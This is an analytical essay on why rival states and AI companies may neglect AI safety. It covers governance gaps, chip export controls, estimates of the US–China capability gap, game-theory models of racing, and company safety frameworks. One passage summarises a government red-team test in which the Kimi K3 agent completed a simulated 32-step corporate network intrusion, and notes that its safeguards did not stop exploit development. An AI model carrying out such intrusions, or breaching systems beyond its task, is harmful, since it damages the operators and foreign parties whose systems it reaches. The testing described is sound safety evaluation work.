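# AI Safety and Reliability Under Great-Power Competition: Why Rivals May Neglect Them and What International Governance Lacks

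## What is missing from the international governance of AI safety and reliability?

International governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the treaties, institutions and informal understandings through which states try to limit the harm that AI systems do, especially outside the country that made them. Little of it is binding. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, found that most existing efforts go no further than transparency, risk classification or voluntary restraint. Few address how the most capable systems are developed, deployed across borders or adopted by armed forces. The first obstacle the paper describes is rivalry between the United States and China, which lead in AI and both put national advantage ahead of cooperation.

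### Reliability, safety, accidents and misuse

Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do, including in conditions nobody tested. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from the system. A system can be reliable and still be unsafe. Suppose a navigation app finds the shortest route between any two addresses, in every town and in all weather. It is very reliable, but its makers never gave it data on weight limits, so every week it directs forty-tonne lorries over a village bridge that can carry only ten tonnes. Making the app more reliable would only send more lorries over the bridge.

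An AI accident is harm from an AI system that neither its developer nor its operator intended, such as an app causing a bridge to collapse. If a man uses the same app to follow a former partner home, that is misuse, because he intends the harm. Governments can fight misuse by restricting access and prosecuting offenders, but neither does much to prevent an accident like the bridge collapse, where everyone involved acted in good faith but lacked a test, a warning or a report of the last near miss.

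Wilkinson and colleagues borrow a slightly different division from the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which sorts risks into malicious use, malfunction and systemic risk. Malfunctions can come from unreliable reasoning, from poor generalisation (a system does well on what it was trained on and badly on anything else) or from a poorly specified objective, as with the navigation app. Systemic risk comes from dependence. If banks, hospitals and food distributors all rely on a few AI providers, a simultaneous failure at those providers could bring all these services to a halt. That failure would also count as an accident unless someone caused it deliberately.

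### Why accidents are an international matter

A developer can publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training that a computer needs to run the model. Anyone can then download this open-weight model, alter it and run it privately. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can still correct it or switch it off. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, sees "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse" in open weights, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. Defects are just as hard to undo, because nobody can recall a file from thousands of private machines in dozens of countries the way a carmaker can recall a car.

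AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own with tools such as a browser, and they can operate any computer they can reach over a network. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as an agent. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in one of ten attempts. The attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network had no active defenders and the testers had asked for the attack, so the result bears mostly on misuse. But an agent with that skill, given a carelessly worded task, could break into systems in another country that its operator never meant it to touch, and that country's government may never have dealt with the agent's developer. The danger is plainer with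 weapons. Wilkinson and colleagues count an autonomous weapon that misidentifies its target among the malfunctions that could trigger an international conflict.

In economics, an externality is a cost of an actor's choice that falls on others and that the actor therefore leaves out of its own calculation. In a hypothetical case, a further round of testing would cost a developer $10 million and avert an expected $4 million of harm at home and $16 million abroad. The total benefit would exceed the cost by $10 million, but the developer's own government, if it counts only its own citizens, faces a net loss of $6 million and has no reason to require the tests. Within one country, a legislature or court could make the developer pay for the damage, but states have no common government that could do this. Foreign governments can bar the product from their markets, but this helps little against a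 downloadable file or an agent running on a server elsewhere.

### Six functions

A governance gap is a function needed to contain an accident that no institution has the mandate or the means to perform. Counting treaties is a poor way to find these gaps, because a treaty can exist while the work goes undone. Suppose a company in one country makes an AI agent that runs on servers in a second country and blacks out a city in a third while managing part of the power grid. Six functions would matter in containing the accident.

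- Shared standards give the grid operator and the developer one meaning for "reliable enough".
- Testing before use puts the agent through conditions like those of the real grid, with someone other than the developer judging the result.
- Notification means that the affected governments learn quickly that the agent has failed, and that nobody has attacked them.
- Independent investigation needs people with access to the logs and the model and no stake in the answer. Other operators of the same agent need their findings most.
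- Compensation pays the people who lost by the blackout. It also puts the missing $16 million back into the developer's calculation.
- Enforcement is whatever happens to a company or a state that ignores the rest.

Kimi K3 shows that assessment can work where enforcement is absent. AISI and CAISI published their assessment a week after Moonshot released the model and before the planned release of its weights. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop software exploits. Neither institute can order a Chinese company to act on such a finding, and Moonshot went on to publish the weights. Investigators would face a different problem. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that private companies hold most of the data on what AI systems can do and how they fail.

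Wilkinson and colleagues are most pessimistic about enforcement. They argue that the US government has no incentive to constrain its companies by treaty when it can regulate them at home if it wants to, and that China cannot accept checks that would open confidential weights and training processes to outsiders. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI but generally cannot override its member states. Governments have at least made a start on notification. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2026 to create a channel for AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

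Wilkinson and colleagues expect rapid progress only after a disaster, as when the Chernobyl accident of 1986 led to international norms on nuclear safety and transparency. But their other cases suggest that a disaster doesn't guarantee progress. The financial crisis of 2007–08 produced new rules for banks, while the response to COVID-19 was disjointed. They conclude that a crisis helps most where institutions and expertise already exist.

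### The competition in December 2026

American companies offer the public the most capable models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that in October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the capability index of the research group Epoch AI, with Google close behind. Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how much earlier a public closed model had first reached an open-weight model's score on a common index. On December 3, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro stood at 337 points, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, stood at 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed models, and so about three months behind Kimi.

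The US government tries to protect the lead by limiting China's access to the specialised chips on which companies train and run large models. It has expanded these export controls since October 2022, though not steadily. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme in January 2025. The Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the scheme, and has now rescinded most of it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Throughout this period, Chinese companies could rent computing power from data centres in third countries. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls, had advised that they did not cover computing capacity provided as a service, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

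A rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restricts such renting. A supplier needs a US licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a set limit. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI.) Morrison Foerster notes that data centres operating together count as one, and that those already serving Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. Most shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because US officials fear that chips will be diverted from there to China. BIS (2026) said the rule is meant to keep companies from getting around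 the existing limits on physical shipments.

China's foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The timing was awkward for safety. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the dispute arose days before the two presidents were to meet in Shenzhen, when officials were about to hold their first dialogue on AI safety.

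Other states matter because the two leaders need them or have to reckon with them. CAISI relies on the United Kingdom's testers as well as its own. The European Union regulates a large market, although Wilkinson and colleagues see it retreating from safety towards competitiveness. Singapore, Malaysia and the other three countries in the new rule host or trade in the hardware, and the United States is seeking closer AI ties with India, Japan and Australia. Russia falls under the same chip restrictions as China, and its nuclear arsenal makes it a party to any military accident between great powers. Most developing countries have no frontier models and depend on American or Chinese technology, so they are exposed to its failures but have little say in how it is tested.

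### Why estimates of the gap differ

Three months is near the low end of the published estimates, and President Trump's figure is the largest. CAISI (2026) found a much longer lag than three months when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, covers only cybersecurity. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate by Mozilla, a nonprofit that advocates open models, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

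| Source | Date (2026) | Basis | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, from DeepSeek's own results | May | Benchmarks that DeepSeek selected | About 2 months |
| CAISI, from its own tests | May | Five fields, some tests non-public | About 8 months |
| AISI, in The Decoder | July | Hacking tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | September | Length of task | About 4.4 months |
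| Barry | October | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | December | General index | About 3 months |
| Trump, in CBS News | Autumn | None given | "At least a year" |

The two CAISI rows concern the same model and differ because of the choice of tests. Public benchmarks can overstate a model's ability, because developers can tune the model for them and their questions can end up in the training data. DeepSeek V4 scored 97% on a public mathematics test, ahead of the 92% of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, but 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on a programming test that CAISI had kept private. Amazon (2026) found the same pattern in Kimi K3.1 Pro, which beat Opus 5.5 by 77.9 to 71.3 on a common coding benchmark but lost by 58.6 to 85.3 on tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses. Amazon sells a competitor to Kimi and chose those tasks itself, but *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks,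 also found a larger gap on private tests (8 to 10 months) than on public ones (4 to 6 months). The gap is probably wider than three months for unfamiliar work, which is where reliability matters.

The size of the gap also depends on the skill tested. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of software exploit in 41 tasks, while the strongest US models achieved it in 20 on average. The date of the estimate matters too, because a lag of this kind grows by a day every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4 and 93 days behind on December 3, although the model had not changed. Two honest analysts can therefore differ by a month if they measure on different dates.

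None of this evidence supports a one-year lead. Raschka notes that companies may have stronger models they have not released, and a president may know about some of them. But Trump did not say how he reached the figure, and he gave it while explaining why the United States would neither slow down nor open its technology to China. He may also have meant a lead in more than models.

In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian shows how loosely people in Washington talk about the US lead over China. They count China's engineers, electricity and data as advantages, although most Chinese-born researchers at American institutions stay there and extra power is of limited use without advanced chips. The size of the lead matters for safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as they are ahead. By that reasoning,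 a three-month lead allows three months of extra testing. Qian asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be before the US could start to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer.

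## Why would rivals accept more risk than either of them wants?

Suppose two states are each developing an AI system. Each must choose between safety and speed without knowing the other's choice. If both choose safety, each gets a benefit worth 3. If both choose speed, each gets only 1, because they have skipped tests and neither has gained on the other. If only one chooses speed, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

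Fast is the better choice whatever the rival does (it "dominates" safe, in game theory terms). A state that chooses fast gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival chooses safe, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival chooses fast. Both states therefore choose fast and get 1, although both would have got 3 by choosing safe. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) treat capability races as an example of it in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a set of test scenarios for AI models.

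These payoffs leave out accidents. Suppose that each side loses 10 if there is an accident, whoever caused it, and that the probability of an accident is 0 if both states are safe, 0.15 if one races, and 0.2 if both race. The table shows each payoff minus the expected loss, first with these probabilities and then with 0.3 instead of 0.2 if both race.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | No accidents | 15% if one races, 20% if both | 15% if one races, 30% if both |
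|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fast | Safe | 4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Safe | Fast | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Fast | Fast | 1 | −1 | −2 |

At 15% and 20%, each state does better by matching its rival, choosing safe against a safe rival (3 versus 2.5) and fast against a fast one (−1 versus −1.5). This is an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each state will be safe if it is sure that the other will be. At 15% and 30%, safe is the better choice whatever the rival does.

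The two states want the same things in all three columns, so which game they are playing depends on their beliefs about the risk. Real cases are also ambiguous. When Cobben and colleagues had a language model sort 604 AI risks involving several actors, it matched each risk to three of six standard games on average.

A state's choice depends on how much risk its own racing adds. Leaving accidents aside, racing is always worth 1 more than holding back, and an accident lowers a state's payoff by 10. A state therefore gains by holding back only if its racing would add more than ten percentage points to the probability of an accident. In the assurance game, the first state to race adds 15 points but the second adds only 5, so once one state races, the other gains by racing too. The second state would join even a far more dangerous race, in which one racer made an accident 60% likely and two made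 it 65% likely.

The two governments may also disagree about the risk. Suppose the first puts it at 5% if one state races and 8% if both do. It then prefers to race whatever its rival does. The second puts the figures at 15% and 20% and would choose safety if its rival did, but it expects the first to race and so races too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious actor determines the outcome in such cases. It adds that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable.

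### How much safety a lead buys

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models safety as a sliding scale instead of a choice between safe and fast. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If it works, the winner gets 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. After a disaster, every team gets 0. A team therefore does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

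Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It then wins, and its expected payoff is about s − Δ. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. Overtaking pays if s − Δ is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest level of safety that does not tempt the laggard:

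s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the leader adopts as much safety as it can without losing the race, since any less would add risk for no benefit. They suggest that teams could reach this point gradually, each cutting its precautions a little in response to the other's last cut.

| Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
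| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

A lead of 0.1 is a tenth of what a team would gain by dropping all its precautions. If full precautions took a year, a three-month lead would be 0.25. At e = 1, the leader could spend three months on precautions, as Amodei's reasoning implies. At e = 0.5, it could spend six, because a less hostile laggard would rather lose to a careful leader than win recklessly. Reducing enmity can therefore improve safety as much as extending the lead. The percentages depend on the assumption that an AI built without precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. Finding out whether real developers cut safety under pressure requires experiments and records.

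Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. The next table applies their formulas to a case with full enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster with two teams | Disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

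More teams usually mean more danger, except when skill counts for much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

Ignorance is always the safest condition in this model, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety would win it the race. But partial knowledge can be more dangerous than full knowledge. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 0.5, the probability of disaster is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both capabilities are public.

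### When information lowers the risk

In Armstrong's model the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, a parameter called decisiveness, m, determines how much a lead improves a state's chance of winning. A state that still leads by 0.1 after its precautions have slowed it down wins 52% of the time at m = 1, 65% at m = 6 and 95% at m = 30. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, lead/enmity), the formula derived above.

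Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. States that find they are far apart compete less, while states that find they are close cut safety to get ahead. The overall effect depends on how much luck decides the winner. If a small gain in performance barely changes the odds, even evenly matched states have little reason to give up safety for it. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, public information was safer than private information when m, which measures how strongly performance affects the odds, was below about 6, and more dangerous above that.

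Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the real number secret. The US Air Force believed that the Soviets were far ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Public knowledge of the real number might have prevented that race. But public knowledge can also speed up a race. The launch of the satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that a close rival had just overtaken it, and President Eisenhower put speed first in a programme he had not treated as urgent. These cases show that both effects are possible, but they are too few, and too obviously picked to fit, to show which is more common.

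Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology iterates on an existing one. Frontier AI models fit that description fairly well. Outside groups publish the gap between American and Chinese models to the day, and if the race is that decisive, news that the gap has narrowed could make both sides less careful.

### Discounting, externality and contest

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) separated the reasons for racing and quantified each. In the paper's scenario, three companies are developing AI during a "takeoff", which begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. A catastrophe at any company destroys all three.

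A company will accept a month's delay if the delay removes enough danger. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the takeoff. A 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a total of 1.39. A racing company accepts another month only if it takes at least 0.083, or 8.3%, off that total. Three things make up this hurdle:

- Discounting accounts for 0.25%. Money earned sooner is worth more, even to a company that counts all the danger it causes.
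- The externality adds 0.50%. Each company bears only a third of the danger that its own speed adds, so it demands three times the reduction.
- The contest adds 7.5%. A company that arrives earlier is more likely to take the commercial prize from its rivals.

If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, discounting would be their only remaining reason to hurry. The takeoff would last 69 months instead of 18, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 6%. If a single company adopted the slow pace alone, the probability would fall only to 57%, because its rivals would slow down only somewhat.

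The contest dominates partly by assumption. Gan assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and then chose a contest strong enough to make them do so, so the 7.5% is a remainder and not a measurement. The contest's share of the extra catastrophe risk also depends on the order of the calculation. It is 91% if Gan removes the contest first and 39% if Gan removes the externality first, for an average of 65%. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe instead of 75%, the average falls to 44%. A more robust finding is that neither force alone produces a race close to the assumed one. Companies would spend 0.33% of their computing power on capability research without the contest, and 3.1% without the externality.

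### Why safer technology can bring faster deployment

Racing also leaves less time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that a faster race shortens the time spent at each level of capability, so researchers will have made less progress on safety when the next level arrives. The research organisation GovAI, in its *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, asks whether better safety research would really make AI safer. It imagines a breakthrough that lets everyone make many AI systems safe with little loss of performance.

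In the assurance game, a safety breakthrough could leave both states worse off. Suppose it halves the probability of an accident, to 7.5% if one state races and 10% if both do. A state that races alone now adds less than ten points of risk, so racing is again the better choice whatever the other state does. Before the breakthrough, two states that trusted each other would both have chosen safety, with no risk of an accident and a payoff of 3 each, but now both race, with a 10% risk and a payoff of 0 each.

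The companies in Gan's model react less drastically, so safety research still reduces the risk. If they kept to their old pace, a 25% rise in the productivity of safety research would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 63%. Because they speed up, it falls only to 66%. Across the larger improvements Gan tried, faster racing cancelled between 26% and 34% of the gain.

### Rivals that can watch and respond

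In the models so far, each player makes one choice and sticks to it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms observe each other and change their development speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. Disaster is possible only while the more capable firm is beyond what safety knowledge can handle. During that time, it can strike at any moment and permanently end both firms' profits.

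A firm's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. If both firms race instead of pacing themselves at speed g, each gains extra growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that speeds up alone gains (1 − g)α, because its rival does not catch up. The outcome depends on how these compare with the hazard, roughly the rate at which disaster threatens a race:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms race. Both earn more that way, even after allowing for disaster.
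- If it is between the two values, they may settle into either racing or pacing. Both prefer pacing, but neither wants to slow down next to a rival that never will.
- If it is above (1 − g)α, perpetual racing is no longer stable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Raising g, the rate at which safety knowledge advances, to 0.9 lowers them to 0.1 and 0.2, so a much smaller hazard is enough to support pacing. In Gan's model, by contrast, companies race harder when safety research improves. The results differ because the models assume different effects of safety progress, and a given breakthrough could have either one. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety progress raises the speed at which firms can advance without any danger, which leaves less to gain from racing, while in Gan's it makes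 every speed less dangerous, which leaves less to gain from slowing down.

In the middle range, the threat of a race can hold the firms back. Each keeps to the slower pace because it expects the other to go to full speed if it cheats. The threat works only if the other firm notices the cheating in time, and pacing can collapse if it doesn't. If g is 0.5 and a firm can hide its progress for six months, it gains a lasting lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival can react.

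Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of a rival's progress could be dangerous. In a single round, a firm with this knowledge can see that a little less safety would win the race. Over a longer competition, the same knowledge protects both sides because each can respond quickly to a breach, which makes a breach less attractive. The longer competition better resembles the one between American and Chinese developers, who release new models every few months. Whether rivals can monitor each other without giving away secrets is a separate problem.

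Fudenberg and Koh modelled firms, but they think their results might apply to the United States and China. The firms in their model care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, so they may race even when the danger is great enough that the public would much rather they did not.

### The self-interested case for a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether states would gain by defecting from a moratorium depends on how bad a loss of control would be. Critics of a moratorium often say that every state would gain by defecting, so none would keep to it. The paper's model has two states that could build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every economically relevant field. A state can race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause for maximum safety, with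 no risk. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser gets 0 if the winner takes everything. If control is lost, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1, so a state may fear catastrophe more than it wants victory.

Their formulas give two thresholds for a pair of equally capable states. A mutual moratorium is stable above the lower threshold, because each state does best to pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, a state does best to pause even if its rival races.

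| Case | A mutual pause is stable if C is above | Pausing is best even against a racer if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser keeps 30% of the prize, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| As in the first row, but a 5% risk for the same gain in speed | 6.8 | 32 |

Another assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust, lies between the two thresholds. Under the first row's assumptions, a government would be in this world if it considered a loss of control three times as bad as victory is good. It would keep a moratorium if it trusted its rival to do the same, and would race otherwise. This result depends heavily on the assumed 15% risk. If the same government believed the risk was 5%, as in the last row, it would race even against a rival that had paused.

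A lead makes agreement harder. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88% of the time if both make the same choice. At C = 3, the leader should pause whatever its rival does. But the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing alone, so it races. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard that is only moderately adversarial, or not very capable, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. A large American lead might therefore make a moratorium easier for Washington to accept and harder for Beijing.

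The 15% is loosely based on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Those answers could support a wide range of other estimates. Roussel and colleagues also cite open letters, opinion polls and the founding of safety institutes since 2023 as signs that people see the danger as growing. These are evidence of greater concern, but they don't show that any government has crossed a threshold. The US president has said that his country will not slow down.

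The pause in this model is also more like a delay for safety than an open-ended ban, because one state still wins safely after both pause. Under an open-ended ban, neither would win the prize. The argument refutes the claim that a moratorium could never be in a state's interest, but it does not show that one is in either state's interest now.

### Whether anybody wins

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the race ends when the first team succeeds, and that only the winner's safety matters. Roussel and colleagues assume the same but list it among their limitations, since a state that lost the race might still build its own system. So far there has been no final winner in AI. Moonshot caught up with an earlier American model within months, and companies in both countries kept competing. That could change if AI speeds up AI research so much that a small lead becomes impossible to close.

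Rivals have less reason to race if none of them can win outright. In Gan's model, the prize for leadership makes up half of what the companies stand to gain. When Gan reduced that share to a quarter, racing companies cut the share of computing power they used for capability research from 50% to 8%, and the probability of catastrophe fell from 75% to 49%.

But without a single winner, more than one developer can cause a disaster. If two states each deploy a system with an independent 10% chance of a serious accident, the chance of at least one accident is 19%. With five states it is 41%. Each state also has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions no longer determine whether a disaster happens. Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled this for states that do not know their own capabilities. In their model, if enmity is total and the loser's precautions matter as much as the winner's,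 both states choose half as much safety as they would if only the winner's mattered. A race without a single winner may be calmer and still produce more accidents.

All these models also assume that a disaster hurts every competitor. A catastrophic loss of control might, but most AI accidents would not. Suppose that in the opening game each rival bears only 2 of the damage from an accident, and people in other countries bear the rest. Even if the probability of an accident is 15% with one racer and 30% with two, a rival gets 3.7 from racing alone, compared with 3 if both stay safe. Against a racer, it gets 0.4 from racing and −0.3 from staying safe, so Fast dominates again. Self-interest may persuade rivals to hold back from a danger that threatens them both, but it gives them much less reason to prevent accidents that mostly harm people in other countries.

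## Does competition actually make developers and governments cut safety?

Anthropic has withdrawn a safety promise and cited competition as a reason, and the US government cites its race with China when it refuses to slow down. It is harder to show that competition has made any AI system less safe, because nobody can observe the same developer with and without a rival.

Many experts consider racing dangerous. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts, conducted in late 2025 over three rounds in which they could read each other's reasons and revise their answers. They rated the severity of competition at 3.49 out of 5, tied for the highest of 24 risks. They also gave it a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nobody took new precautions, with a catastrophe meaning, for example, more than a million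 deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the description they rated already included the claim that racing makes unsafe releases more likely, so their answers cannot show whether it does.

### A race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of strangers race each other online. They told each person to act for a company competing with another for "technological supremacy". They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished.

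In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe and then saw the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward by one step and Unsafe by 1.5. Players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

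A winner could still suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was proportional to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, and that a player's general taste for gambling would affect the choice. Neither prediction held. The payoffs may explain why the first one failed. The last three columns of the table show what a player could expect to earn in a nine-round race against a rival who always chose Safe.

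| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices after round 1 | Always Safe | Unsafe once | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 59 | 109 | 109 |
| 60% | 56% | 59 | 103 | 49 |
| 90% | 56% | 59 | 99 | 12 |

One Unsafe choice was enough to beat a Safe rival, and it carried only a 10% risk even in the 90% group. Some Unsafe play therefore made sense at every level of risk.

The rival's last move predicted a player's choice better than the maximum risk did. In a simple version of the analysis, an Unsafe move by the rival more than doubled the odds of an Unsafe choice in the next round, so a player otherwise equally likely to choose either would choose Unsafe about 70% of the time. Players may have been copying each other, or some pairs may have been riskier than others throughout. When Fernández Domingos and Han allowed for differences between pairs, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly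 missed statistical significance.

The evidence that falling behind makes players choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title implies. If both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. That result was significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, however, the estimates suggest that those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again.

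Every player had a rival, so the experiment cannot show that people take more risks with a rival than without one. Fernández Domingos and Han found the effects of position and of the rival's move only by exploring the data after their predictions had failed. The experiment is even weaker evidence about how states behave. A setback hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI accident can also hurt rivals and bystanders. The players were individuals competing for a few pounds, while governments have advisers, voters and years to negotiate.

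### What companies have promised

Leading AI companies publish frameworks listing the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 lets the company reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without such safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

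The last condition stops companies from endlessly undercutting each other, but it ties their standards to those of the least careful one. If OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a dangerous model whose safeguards score 3, OpenAI could lower its own to 4. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as the rival's conduct gets worse, because weakening the safeguards on a second model adds little danger if anyone can already use a dangerous model with hardly any.

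Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, but the clause only gives permission, so OpenAI's actions would be better evidence. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. But OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a growing set of automated tests designed to keep up with more frequent releases, so shorter reviews were not necessarily weaker.

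Anthropic had made a stronger pledge to stop training more capable models if their abilities outran its safeguards, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. One executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*.

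The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Anthropic was therefore acting on what it expected its rivals to do, like a player in an assurance game who races because the other side probably will.

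Anthropic's policy now commits it to delay development in two situations. If Anthropic is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it has lost its lead. If all its leading competitors can make such a case, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay when a careless rival is level or close behind, which is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too.

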